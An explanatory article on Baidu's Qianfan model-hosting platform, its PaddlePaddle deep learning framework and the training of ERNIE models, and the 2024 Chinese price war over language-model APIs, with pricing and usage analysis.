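# Baidu's Qianfan platform, PaddlePaddle and the Chinese price war over language models

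## Qianfan: how Baidu sells access to AI models

Qianfan is the cloud platform through which Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells access to AI models. It offers Baidu's own models, called ERNIE, and models from other companies. Its customers, mainly businesses and software developers, send text or images to a model running on Baidu's computers and receive an answer, and Baidu charges them by the amount of text. Baidu trains and runs ERNIE with PaddlePaddle, its own open-source software framework. In May 2024, during a price war among Chinese AI companies, Baidu made two of the smaller ERNIE models free for business users, which started a dispute over who gained from the decision. A separate dispute concerns how much control Baidu keeps over what customers do with its models.

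Robin Li founded Baidu in Beijing in January 2000, and search is still its core business. Baidu was the first of China's large technology companies to release a chatbot modelled on ChatGPT, but chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI soon became more popular, as Fortune (2025) reported. Developers around the world also paid more attention to open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The loss of its early lead helps to explain both Baidu's price cuts and its willingness to offer competitors' products.

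### Tokens, APIs and inference

Language models handle text in pieces called tokens. A token can be a single character, a short word or part of a long word. Google's *Count tokens for Gemini models* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, but this applies only to Gemini models, because each family of models has its own vocabulary of tokens and divides the same sentence differently. Baidu's *qianfan.resources.tools package* gives developers a rough rule for its early ERNIE models of one token for each Chinese character and 1.3 for each English word. Newer vocabularies use fewer tokens for Chinese. Baidu's *模型token计算说明*, a guide to counting tokens from October 2025, uses the example of a phrase with eight Chinese characters and one English word, which would be 9.3 tokens under the old rule but is five in the vocabularies of both DeepSeek-V3 and ERNIE 4.5. Prices per token are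 therefore hard to compare across models without knowing how each model divides text.

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference, and it uses processor time, so every answer costs the seller money. In model-as-a-service, the seller keeps the model on its own computers and customers pay to use it, usually by the token. Customers don't have to buy specialised chips, but they never hold a copy of the model.

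### One request, step by step

A new customer registers with Baidu's cloud division and proves their identity. *百度智能云—千帆 ModelBuilder API的简单调用(Java)*, a developer's tutorial, warns that Qianfan will not work until this check is complete. Baidu's text-recognition service runs on the same cloud accounts, and according to a user's guide to that service, *如何快速获取百度文字识别API Key* (很酷cat, 2025), individuals supply identity card details, while companies supply a business licence and information about their legal representative. Approval usually takes one or two working days. Baidu can therefore link the key behind a request to a verified person or company.

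The customer then creates an API key, a long string of characters that works as a password for software. The procedure has varied. In Baidu's *零基础调用文心大模型4.5API实操手册* (2025), a beginner's guide to ERNIE 4.5, the customer registers a named application, receives an ID and two keys, authorises the services the application may use, and exchanges the keys for a temporary pass. In Baidu's *Quick Start*, an April 2026 guide on its international site, the customer needs only one key, which also gives access to Baidu's tools for building applications.

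The customer's program then sends Qianfan a request with the key in the header. The body contains the name of a model, such as "ernie-3.5-8k", and a list of messages, each with a role. A system message gives standing instructions, and a user message contains the question. Optional settings control how random the answer's wording is and whether the answer arrives piece by piece as the model generates it. The format is so close to OpenAI's that Baidu's Python example uses OpenAI's software library, with Baidu's address and key filled in. A developer can move a program written for OpenAI's models to Qianfan by changing a few lines, and can switch from Qianfan to another compatible seller about as easily.

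The answer comes back with an identifier, a time stamp, a note of whether the text was cut short, a flag for unsafe input and a token count. An older Baidu API manual includes complete records of such exchanges. In one, a user asks MPT-7B-Instruct, a model from the company MosaicML, to introduce the Great Wall. The request counts as 5 tokens when it opens the conversation, but as 34 when it follows a one-word greeting and the model's reply, because the customer's program must send the earlier messages again each time. In that longer exchange the answer took 396 tokens, for a total of 430. When Baidu ran the same conversation again, the answer took 474. A customer can work out the size of a question in advance, but not the length of the answer.

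Extra instructions also add to the token count. Baidu's guide to counting tokens gives the example of a short question about the weather in Shanghai and Beijing, sent to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a description of a weather-lookup function the model may call. The question is seven tokens long, but the function description and the standard wording around it bring the whole input to 181.

Baidu charges different rates for input and output. On 30 August 2026, ERNIE 5.0 cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $5.60 per million output tokens, according to AnotherWrapper's *ERNIE 5.0 Pricing*. At those rates, an exchange of 34 input tokens and 396 output tokens would cost a little over a fifth of a US cent, nearly all of it for the output. Companies can also subscribe to an enterprise "Token Plan", which Baidu launched on 24 June 2026. The plan puts a company's purchasing and management of AI use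 in one place, the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *百度千帆正式发布Token Plan企业版*.

### What else customers can do, and on whose computers

Companies can adapt a general model that doesn't suit their work. The contents list of Qianfan's older manual, Baidu's *文心一言-千帆大模型平台*, includes two ways to do this. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies sample questions with the answers it wants, and the platform trains the model further on them. In further pre-training, which comes before any question-and-answer training, the model learns from a larger body of text, such as an industry's documents. Customers can also import a model from elsewhere. They then publish the adapted or imported model as a service with its own address and choose where it runs on Baidu's cloud computers. Baidu's *qianfan.model package* lists the options as a private pool of computing resources or public resources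 shared with other customers.

Customers can build applications with a set of tools called AppBuilder. Many of these applications use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the customer's own documents and passes the relevant passages to the model along with the question. Others are agents, programs in which a model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. According to Baidu's introduction to the AppBuilder programming kit, which LangDB reproduces, a developer can run the application as an independent web service or upload it to Baidu's cloud. An application on the customer's own server still calls models on Qianfan, so it sends Baidu any passages it retrieves from company files along with the question.

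The same holds when the model comes from another company. Baidu offers DeepSeek, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM models alongside ERNIE and serves them from its own computing clusters. A customer who picks DeepSeek on Qianfan sends text to Baidu, and DeepSeek need not be involved in the request.

Private deployment is the exception. Baidu Geek Talk's *Baidu Intelligent Cloud Qianfan AppBuilder*, an article from Baidu's engineers, presents private and hybrid installation as options for AppBuilder 3.0. A private installation runs on computers set aside for the customer, typically its own, while a hybrid one keeps part of the work in Baidu's cloud. This suits organisations that cannot send their data outside and can pay for the hardware. On 30 June 2025 Baidu also published the weights of the ERNIE 4.5 models (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), so anyone with suitable computers can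 download and run them without a contract.

### From launch to agents

Baidu launched the platform on 27 March 2023 as Wenxin Qianfan, after the Chinese name for ERNIE. Price was a selling point from the first day. The launch headline on DoNews' *百度智能云*, a page collecting the outlet's coverage of Baidu's cloud division, described the platform as cheaper than ChatGPT, and the summary advertised slide presentations in three minutes and digital presenters for online sales. Baidu also added models from other developers early on. One of its older programming kits, preserved on pkg.go.dev, has entries for Meta's Llama 2 and the open model BLOOMZ alongside those for ERNIE.

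In March 2024 Baidu added five smaller ERNIE models. A smaller model performs fewer calculations for each token, so it answers faster and costs less to run, usually at some loss of ability. Gizmochina reported what each was for and how Baidu rated it:

| Model | Intended use | Baidu's claims |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Speed | General text work, including long documents | Handles up to 128,000 tokens at once; rivals the top ERNIE models in particular fields |
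| ERNIE Lite | Simpler tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text | 20% better performance and 53% lower inference cost than its predecessor, ERNIE Bot Turbo |
| ERNIE Tiny | Search, recommendation and recognising what a user wants | 32% cheaper than ERNIE 3.5, with 3.5% more dialogue interactions in a recommendation test |
| ERNIE Character | Game characters and customer-service chatbots with a set personality | None in figures |
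| ERNIE Functions | Calling outside tools or a company's internal software | None in figures |

These comparisons are between new and older ERNIE models, so they show where Baidu was looking for savings but not how the range compared with competitors' models. Inference on Lite cost about half as much as on its predecessor, which made the model far less expensive to give away. Two months later, Baidu made Speed and Lite free.

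Qianfan's emphasis has since moved from models to agents. In August 2025 Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, told a company conference that all the intelligence generated by computing would end up packaged in agents, according to Deep News' *Baidu's Shen Dou* (2025). In March 2026 the cloud business released several products based on the agent software OpenClaw. One of them, DuClaw, runs in a web browser, needs no API key and costs 17.8 yuan for the first month, DoNews reported. Baidu now calls Qianfan a platform "centered on Agent development" on its product page. A seller of tokens has a commercial reason to favor agents. A chatbot typically answers a question with one call to a model, whereas an agent may make a new call at every step, and each call can include the instructions, the tool descriptions and the record of the work so far.

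In August 2026 Baidu's cloud business reportedly renamed its platform product division the intelligent-agent division and moved model-as-a-service and Qianfan into a separate infrastructure division. TechNode's *Baidu Cloud reportedly separates its AI agent and MaaS businesses* (2026) attributes this account to the Chinese outlet LatePost. Internet Info Agency (2026) added that Hou Zhenyu heads the infrastructure unit and Yin Dawei the agent unit, both under Shen Dou, and that finished agent products such as Baidu Dazi and Miaoda belong to Yin's unit. If these reports are right, one Baidu division now manages sales of both model calls and computing power, while another sells the agents that ordinary office workers use. Baidu still offers new ERNIE models through Qianfan. On 11 November 2026 it opened API access there to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, which, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens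 API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), is the first version of ERNIE 5.5 to undergo post-training, the later stage that shapes a raw model into a usable assistant.

### How many customers, and why Baidu hosts its rivals

The figures for Qianfan's size come from Baidu itself and are limited. At the March 2024 launch, the company said that 80,000 businesses were on the platform and that daily usage had grown 97% in a quarter. BTW Media reported the same figures. Without a starting level, the growth rate is little help in judging how much people used the platform, and the count of businesses does not separate paying customers from those that had only tried it. In September 2025 Baidu reported much larger totals of 23.33 million developers and 760,000 companies, but these cover the combined PaddlePaddle and ERNIE "ecosystem", including users of the free framework. Comparing them with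 the 80,000 would suggest much faster growth for Qianfan than anyone outside Baidu can verify.

Baidu's financial results suggest why it would host competitors' models. Revenue from its AI cloud infrastructure reached 7.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Pulse 2.0's *Baidu*, a summary of the results. Within that, revenue from renting out graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, rose 283%. Neither figure isolates Qianfan's token sales, but Baidu can earn money from a processor in its data centre whether the chip is running ERNIE or DeepSeek. And because the developers of the open models publish the weights, Baidu can offer a popular rival without having trained it.

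Turning such models away would not have protected ERNIE much either. Customers who wanted DeepSeek could have got it from another cloud company and moved their other computing business there too. Fortune noted that Baidu had put DeepSeek's R1 model into its own search engine by March 2025, so it could not easily have told customers that ERNIE was enough for every purpose. Baidu may also benefit from running the platform where companies choose their models. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua told 中国商报, in *百度推出大模型交易所 助力企业更好使用AI* (2026), that a platform like Ciyuansuo, the exchange for model access that Baidu presented in November 2026, could gain more influence over how users reach models.

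Offering other companies' models on Qianfan exposes Baidu's own ERNIE models to competition. In November 2026 the price tracker modelcompare.dev (2026) listed GLM-5.3 Flash, as served by Baidu, alongside the ERNIE models, and a customer who prefers GLM may need to change little more than the model's name in the request.

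## PaddlePaddle: what the framework does and how much independence it gives Baidu

PaddlePaddle is a deep learning framework, which is software for defining, training and running neural networks. Its main foreign counterparts are PyTorch, which began at Meta, and Google's TensorFlow. Baidu wrote PaddlePaddle for its own products and published the code in 2016. The name comes from "parallel distributed deep learning", which means spreading the training of a network over many processors.

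People disagree about how much independence PaddlePaddle gives Baidu. Some argue that a Chinese framework that works with Chinese chips protects Baidu, and China more widely, from foreign restrictions. Others argue that PaddlePaddle has little reach because most researchers work in PyTorch and most developers release their models for it.

### Training a very small network

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations, and the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, determine its answers. Suppose a network with two weights predicts a taxi fare from the length of the trip. It multiplies the distance by the first weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by the second weight. With weights of 1 and 3, a trip of 2 kilometres gives a prediction of 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 yuan.

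If the real fare was 10 yuan, the prediction is 4 yuan too low. A common measure of error is the square of the difference, which here is 16. The program next works out the gradients, the rates at which the error changes as each weight changes. For the second weight the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, and for the first it is 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 × 2 = −48. Both are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising the first would reduce it faster. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If the step is 0.01 times the gradient, the weights become 1.48 and 3.16, the prediction rises to 9.35 yuan and the error falls to about 0.42. Real training repeats this over a great many examples.

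ERNIE 5.0 has trillions of weights, too many for anyone to write out the gradients by hand. With a framework, the developer writes only the network and the measure of error. The framework records each operation, works backwards through the record to find every gradient, and updates the weights. It also supplies fast versions of common operations for the chips it runs on.

### Graphs, the CINN compiler and distributed training

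Developers call the record of operations a computation graph. Some early frameworks used static graphs, in which the developer described the whole calculation first and the framework optimised it before running anything. *Machine Learning in Python* (2020) places PaddlePaddle in this group, along with Microsoft's CNTK and Facebook's Caffe2. With a dynamic graph, each operation runs as soon as the program reaches it. The developer can inspect results as the program runs, and some networks can process sentences of different lengths without padding them to the same size. But the framework receives one operation at a time, so it can optimise less in advance.

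PaddlePaddle now supports both static and dynamic graphs. *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023), a survey of the field, describes this as one of PaddlePaddle's distinguishing features. However, PyTorch, which began with dynamic graphs, has also had a built-in compiler since 2023.

PaddlePaddle's compiler is called CINN. *PaddleMaterials* (2026), an account of a materials-science toolkit that uses it, explains how a dynamic program becomes a static one. If the whole calculation can be fixed in advance, the software translates the source code directly. Otherwise, a tool called SOT follows the lower-level instructions that Python runs, captures what it can, and leaves the rest to run normally. CINN then merges neighbouring operations. In the taxi network, the first multiplication and the check for negative numbers would normally be two jobs for the processor, which would write the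 result of the first to memory and read it back for the second. Merging makes them one job. Finally, CINN generates code for the particular chip. Developers who use the toolkit only have to mark the parts of their model that CINN may compile, and don't have to write a second version.

Large models also need many processors at once, and the framework has to divide the work between them. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) presented a system that adapts this division to the model and the available hardware. The paper left networks that change during training for future work.

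### How Baidu trained ERNIE 5.0

The fullest public account of PaddlePaddle at work on a very large model is the infrastructure chapter of Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (February 2026). According to the chapter's opening sentence, Baidu built the training of ERNIE 5.0 on PaddlePaddle. The chapter doesn't mention the framework again, so it is unclear which of the techniques it describes belong to the published framework and which Baidu wrote specifically for this model.

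ERNIE 5.0 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so less than 3% of the model is active at a time. This reduces computation, but all the experts still take up memory, and tokens have to travel between processors to reach the right ones. Baidu dealt with these demands by dividing the work in five ways at once, known as hybrid parallelism.

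| Method | How it divides the work | Setting for ERNIE 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Several processors share each large calculation | 4-way |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different processors hold successive groups of layers and pass results along | 12-way |
| Expert parallelism | Different processors hold different experts | 64-way |
| Data parallelism | Copies of the model learn from different examples, and the processors share out the records needed for updating weights | Not stated |
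| Context parallelism | Several processors share one long text | Not stated |

Memory still ran out at times, especially early in training, when the model sent too many tokens to the same experts. Baidu stored intermediate results as 8-bit numbers to save space, and its software moved some of them out of the processor's memory when that memory was about to overflow.

ERNIE 5.0 also handles images, video and sound. Separate models called tokenizers first convert these into tokens. A video takes far more work to convert than a sentence, so if the tokenizers shared processors with the main model, some processors would sit idle while others caught up. Baidu put the tokenizers on separate machines, which the main model calls over the network, and can add more machines as needed.

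FlashMask helps train models on a mix of text and images. When a model processes a token, a mask determines which other tokens it may take into account. In text these are only the earlier ones, but nearby parts of an image can draw on each other in both directions, so a batch of mixed examples needs many different masks. In Baidu's tests, FlashMask handled this calculation up to 200% faster than FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool. Training as a whole, which involves many other steps, sped up by more than 20%. A later version, FlashMask-4, went into ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026).

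The last part of the system is for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, other software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Baidu runs the generation of answers, the scoring and the weight updates as separate systems under one controller, so that slow attempts don't hold up everything else. With this setup, short answers finish first and could dominate the training, so a buffer keeps the examples in their original order. Small rounding differences between the generating and training systems can also make learning unstable, so both use the same 8-bit operations.

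ERNIE 5.0 is good evidence that PaddlePaddle can support training at the largest scale, but weaker evidence that it makes Baidu independent. Baidu used DeepEP, a library from DeepSeek, to move data between machines, and part of its memory management relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips. At least some of the system therefore depended on American technology, even though the framework was Chinese. Baidu also didn't train the same model in PyTorch for comparison, so the speed of individual parts such as FlashMask doesn't show which framework is better overall.

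### FastDeploy and ERNIEKit

Baidu also publishes tools for people who want to work with ERNIE on their own computers. One of these, FastDeploy, runs trained models. Like Qianfan, it accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and its commands match those of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models that is based on PyTorch. Developers who know vLLM have little to learn, according to Hugging Face's *Unleashing the Full Potential of ERNIE4.5 using FastDeploy*. In the guide's example, a single processor holds the largest ERNIE 4.5 text model, with its weights compressed to 2 bits each. The model has 300 billion weights, which would take up about 600 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits but take up about 75 at 2 bits.

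ERNIEKit lets developers fine-tune ERNIE on their own examples without using Qianfan's service or sending Baidu the data. Both tools use PaddlePaddle, so an outside developer may adopt the framework simply because it comes with the tool.

### Protection from foreign restrictions

One argument for a domestic framework is that Chinese chips need their own software. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and CUDA works only with Nvidia's hardware. Baidu can adapt PaddlePaddle to Chinese chips without waiting for foreign engineers to accept the changes. It is well placed to do this because it also has its own line of chips, Kunlun. Baidu (2026) advertised its AI products as a "full-stack" range in November 2026.

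This argument has practical support. PaddlePaddle has a separate code library for connecting new kinds of chip. The chips that FastDeploy supports include the S60, from the Chinese company Enflame. According to PaddlePaddle's *Enflame gcu*, a developer can move an ERNIE 4.5 model from a GPU to the S60 without changing the code. This preparation would save time if Baidu lost access to Nvidia's chips.

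But Chinese chips can also run PyTorch software. Baidu wrote an extension that lets vLLM run on Kunlun chips. Baidu Geek Talk's *How Baidu’s vLLM‑Kunlun Plugin Powered MiMo Flash V2 on Kunlun XPU* describes how Baidu's engineers used it to get a 309-billion-parameter Xiaomi model working in two days, with results they considered comparable to those on a GPU. Developers can run Baidu's picture generator, ERNIE-Image, on Huawei chips through Huawei's PyTorch adapter, as the installation guide in GitCode's *ernie image* explains. Huawei and the chipmaker Cambricon also sent speakers to a PyTorch conference in Shanghai in September 2026, which included a talk on making PyTorch independent of any particular make of chip, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*.

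PyTorch is also open source, so no government could take back the copies that Chinese companies already have. A foreign restriction could still make it harder for those companies to influence new versions or get help from the main developers. PaddlePaddle gives Baidu some protection against that and a staff of engineers who understand the whole system, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

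### How many people use PaddlePaddle

Baidu's main evidence of wide use is its combined count for PaddlePaddle and ERNIE. Its chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, put this at 23.33 million developers and 760,000 organisations, according to Deep News' *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* (2025). The *PaddlePaddle* page of an online guide to AI infrastructure gives an earlier count of 21.85 million developers and 670,000 enterprises.

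These numbers are too large to be a count of people who regularly write software with PaddlePaddle. China has just over 12 million developers of all kinds, and 22.8 million people worldwide actively contribute to open-source projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*. Baidu's total is almost twice the number of developers in China and slightly above the number of GitHub contributors. It probably includes students, people who tried a tool once, and ERNIE users who have never used PaddlePaddle. If it is a running total, it also includes people who have since left. It may be a fair measure of how many people have come across Baidu's AI tools, but it is weak evidence of how many depend on PaddlePaddle.

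Activity on GitHub suggests a narrower kind of success. The most popular PaddlePaddle project is PaddleOCR, which reads text from images and documents in more than 80 languages. In August 2025, PaddlePaddle's GitHub page showed that PaddleOCR had 52,400 stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. The framework itself had far fewer, the project for ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIEKit had 7,400, and FastDeploy had 3,400. Someone who wants to extract the text from a scanned invoice can use PaddleOCR without caring which framework it runs on. Its popularity shows that Baidu can make a tool people want, but not that they would choose PaddlePaddle to build their own models.

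There is little independent evidence of how widely PaddlePaddle is used. *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* describes its acceptance outside Chinese technology circles as limited, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. The framework's share of research or commercial work remains uncertain.

Baidu published ERNIE 4.5 in separate versions for PaddlePaddle and PyTorch, labelled "-Paddle" and "-PT", as Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Base* explains. A model's weights are tables of numbers, so Baidu can train a model in one framework and rearrange the tables for another. For a later reasoning model, it chose a format common among PyTorch users to be consistent with the wider community, according to PaddlePaddle's *ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B-Thinking*. FastDeploy can read that format too.

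In November 2026 Baidu released ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base with support from the developers of vLLM and SGLang, another program based on PyTorch. Baidu also supplied its own vLLM extension for the model, 智东西's *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) reported. Outsiders can now use the newest open ERNIE models without installing PaddlePaddle, and Baidu evidently expects many of them to prefer this. That supports the view that PaddlePaddle's reach is narrow, but it doesn't make the framework less useful inside Baidu.

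### What the Apache licence allows

Baidu publishes PaddlePaddle under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Anyone may use the code, change it, sell products that contain it, and keep their changes private. Those who pass the code on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. A user who sues, claiming that the software infringes a patent, loses the patent rights granted by the licence. The licence does not grant the right to use Baidu's trademarks.

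None of these conditions restricts what the software is used for, and users don't have to register or tell Baidu what they are making. A company could train a surveillance system with PaddlePaddle on its own computers, and Baidu would have no right under the licence to object and might never find out. The country's laws would still apply, but enforcing them would be up to the authorities. The copyright permission is irrevocable, so Baidu can't withdraw it for existing copies. It could put stricter terms on a future version, but users could keep using the old one.

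The framework's licence doesn't cover models trained with it, so each set of ERNIE weights has its own terms. Baidu chose Apache 2.0 again for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, but the Base model has separate terms, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

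## The 2024 price war and the dispute over who gained

On 21 May 2024, after two weeks of price cuts by its competitors, Baidu stopped charging business users for two of its smaller models, ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite. Baidu still had to supply computing power for every answer from these models on Qianfan, whereas an extra download of PaddlePaddle costs it almost nothing. Supporters of the cuts argued that more firms could now afford to build products with AI. Sceptics saw cheap models as a way to sell cloud services, and worried about start-ups that had little to sell besides their models.

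### The price cuts of May 2024

Prices were already falling before the spring of 2024. In November 2023 Baidu changed how it counted tokens, which made its models about 20% cheaper, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China as Alibaba Cloud enters the fray*. Prices began to fall much faster on 6 May 2024, when DeepSeek, an AI company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released DeepSeek-V2 at 0.001 yuan per 1,000 input tokens and 0.002 yuan per 1,000 output tokens. That was about a hundredth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4, as Chen and Zheng (2024) reported in *Baidu Follows Alibaba's Steep LLM Price Cut With Two Free Ernie Bot Models*. Baidu was then charging 0.12 yuan per 1,000 output tokens for ERNIE 4.0, its most advanced model, 60 times as much as DeepSeek.

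Other companies responded within days. Baidu's old prices in the table come from Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free*, and iFlytek's price comes from Lim (2024), *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*.

| Date in 2024 | Company and model | New price in yuan per 1,000 tokens | Old price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V2 | 0.001 input, 0.002 output | New model |
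| 11 or 13 May (reports differ) | Zhipu AI, GLM-3-Turbo | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | 0.0008 | New model |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 0.0005 input | 0.02 input |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, ERNIE Speed | Free | 0.004 input, 0.008 output |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, ERNIE Lite | Free | 0.003 input, 0.006 output |
| 22 May | iFlytek, Spark | 0.021 input | Not stated |

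ByteDance said its price was 99.3% below the industry average. iFlytek also cut its price but still charged about 26 times as much as ByteDance.

Zhang Junlin, who heads new-technology research and development at Sina Weibo, told Chen and Zheng that when one internet company cuts prices, the others have to follow or risk falling behind. Baidu's announcement came four hours after Alibaba's, which fits this explanation well. Baidu may have prepared the decision earlier, but chose to announce it as a response to a competitor.

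### What Baidu gave away

Suppose a company sends a million queries, each with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At the old prices, this would have cost 8,000 yuan on ERNIE Speed or 6,000 yuan on ERNIE Lite, split equally between input and output. From 21 May, both models were free. But two weeks earlier, the company could already have saved three-quarters of its ERNIE Speed bill by switching to DeepSeek-V2, where the same work would have cost 2,000 yuan.

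The announcement didn't cover ERNIE 4.0. At that model's early May price, the output alone in this example would have cost 60,000 yuan. Baidu also kept charging consumers 59.90 yuan a month for the best version of its chatbot, ERNIE Bot. That subscription was separate from the per-token fees businesses had paid for Speed and Lite.

A rate limit could make a free model much less useful to a busy customer. Neither Pandaily nor KrASIA mentioned one for Speed or Lite. SiliconFlow, another Chinese platform, allowed 1,000 requests and 50,000 tokens a minute on its free models, according to its guide to rate limits. If input and output both count towards the token limit, the million queries in the example would take almost three weeks.

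### Whether price was keeping businesses out

The companies selling the models argued most openly that low prices widened access. Liu Weiguang, who ran Alibaba's public cloud business, said his company had "lowered the threshold" for enterprises to use language models, as Le reported in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*. ByteDance's cloud unit, Volcano Engine, welcomed Alibaba's price cut and said it would help companies explore AI at lower cost. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, made a similar argument the following year, presenting two cheaper ERNIE models as a way to help developers build the best possible applications, according to 21CTO's *Baidu Launches Low-Cost ERNIE 4.5 Turbo & X1 Turbo Multimodal AI Models*.

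Their argument is weak for small experiments. A trial of 10,000 queries on ERNIE Speed cost 80 yuan at the old prices, which would hardly have stopped a business from trying an idea. Even a million queries cost less than two weeks' pay for a programmer earning, say, 20,000 yuan a month, and designing, testing and maintaining a product usually takes much longer than that. The argument is stronger for very large volumes of work. A shopping site using ERNIE Speed to read 100 million product descriptions and customer comments a month would have paid 800,000 yuan. Many such tasks are worth doing only if each answer costs very little.

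Quality was another obstacle. A Baidu insider told Pandaily that customers really care about how well a model works, and that they should consider response speed as well as price. Baidu had an interest in saying so while it was still charging for ERNIE 4.0, but Zhang Yi, a cloud analyst at the research firm Canalys, made much the same point. Zhang expected the price cuts to attract some customers in the short term but thought models would have to become more useful to win a broader group. Gizmochina reported that Baidu claimed top-level performance for ERNIE Speed only in particular fields. A firm using it for other tasks could therefore save on tokens but spend more on staff to correct the answers.

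KrASIA reported that price had become a major consideration for companies building on language models, and that expensive large models had lost some of their appeal. But many of these companies were already using AI, so the price cuts probably did more to change which models they used than to bring in firms that had stayed away because of the cost.

### Whether use rose afterwards

Baidu's published figures suggest rapid growth. In mid-May 2024 Li told investors that ERNIE was handling 200 million calls and about 250 billion tokens a day, Pandaily reported. Six weeks later, Mr Branding's *Baidu's Ernie 4.0 Turbo Boosts API Capacity to Handle 500 Million Queries Daily* (2024) reported 500 million queries a day. If "calls" and "queries" mean the same thing, daily use had risen to two and a half times its May level.

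The headline on Mr Branding, a blog, describes the 500 million as capacity, which can be much higher than actual use. Both figures also apply to ERNIE as a whole. Baidu was rebuilding its search engine around ERNIE at the time, so some of the increase could have come from web searchers who had never heard of Qianfan. Baidu also released a faster flagship model, ERNIE 4.0 Turbo, at the end of June.

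Demand was growing even where Baidu hadn't cut prices. By Baidu's account, daily use of Qianfan had nearly doubled in a quarter before Speed and Lite became free. ERNIE Bot had 300 million users by the middle of 2024 (Fan, 2024, *Baidu launches advanced AI model*) and 430 million that November, while its best version still required a subscription. Making Speed and Lite free very likely led to more calls to those models. But Baidu has not published separate counts for them, so outsiders can't tell how many of the extra calls came from new customers rather than existing ones who had switched from a paid model.

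### Free models as a way to sell cloud services

Zhang Yi also pointed out that many of the companies cutting prices sold cloud computing and hoped that more customers for their models would increase demand for their other services. KrASIA compared the models to a "storefront". A business that starts with a free model may later rent processors, store its files or pay for a better model. Baidu recommended ERNIE Speed as a base for fine-tuning, which uses computing time that a cloud company can charge for.

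Baidu's accounts make this explanation plausible, because the company had little revenue to lose. Its AI cloud business took in 4.7 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2024, and generative AI contributed 6.9% of that, or about 324 million yuan. Li's usage figures give a rough upper limit on the revenue Baidu gave up. If paying customers had sent all 250 billion daily tokens to ERNIE Speed, and Baidu had charged the higher output price for every one, they would have paid 2 million yuan a day, or about 180 million a quarter. That is less than 4% of the cloud business's revenue. The real loss must have been much smaller, since many of those tokens went through other models or Baidu's own products. But Baidu still had to pay for the processors, and that cost would grow with every new user of the free models.

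Baidu also told investors that generative AI was helping its cloud business both directly, through sales of AI services, and indirectly, through new opportunities for its traditional cloud services. The company was therefore already counting on the kind of sales Zhang described.

Baidu's cloud revenue did grow, by 26% in the last quarter of 2024, which Fortune attributed to developers looking for computing power. By the second quarter of 2026, AI-related businesses made up half of Baidu's general business revenue, up from 38% a year earlier, according to Pulse 2.0. But demand for AI processors was rising everywhere, and Baidu might have rented out just as many without the free models. Baidu hasn't published the share of Speed and Lite users who later bought something else, which would be the best evidence of the free models' effect.

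Baidu also had less hold on its customers than calling the free models bait suggests. A business that used only the free calls could easily switch to another compatible seller, though one that had fine-tuned a model and stored its data with Baidu would find it harder to leave. The offer did not keep ERNIE in the lead either. TechNode reported that on Baidu's earnings call for the second quarter of 2026, management said ERNIE would return to the industry's top tier, in effect admitting that it had slipped.

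### Start-ups without a cloud business

A start-up that sells only access to its models can't make up for a low price by renting out servers. Kai-Fu Lee, chief executive of the start-up 01.AI, said on 21 May that it would not join the price war. Its newest model, Yi-Large, stayed at 0.02 yuan per 1,000 tokens, 25 times what ByteDance charged for Doubao Pro. Such a company could hold its price only as long as customers believed its model was worth the difference. Better engineering could lower its costs, but it still couldn't undercut a free model. Some start-ups were already looking for other income. Moonshot AI had begun letting users of its chatbot pay a tip for faster service, according to Business Standard's *Chinese tech giants cut prices of language models used to power AI chatbots* (2024).

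DeepSeek started the price war, and Zhipu AI cut its price next, before any of the large cloud companies. DeepSeek's lower price may still have been profitable. KrASIA reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, could earn up to $35.40 an hour from each fully busy server, at a gross margin of more than 70%. Few start-ups could copy this, because High-Flyer had a hedge fund's money and more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Zhipu is a better example of an ordinary start-up under pressure. It cut its price by 80% and raised the free allowance for new users from 5 million tokens to 25 million.

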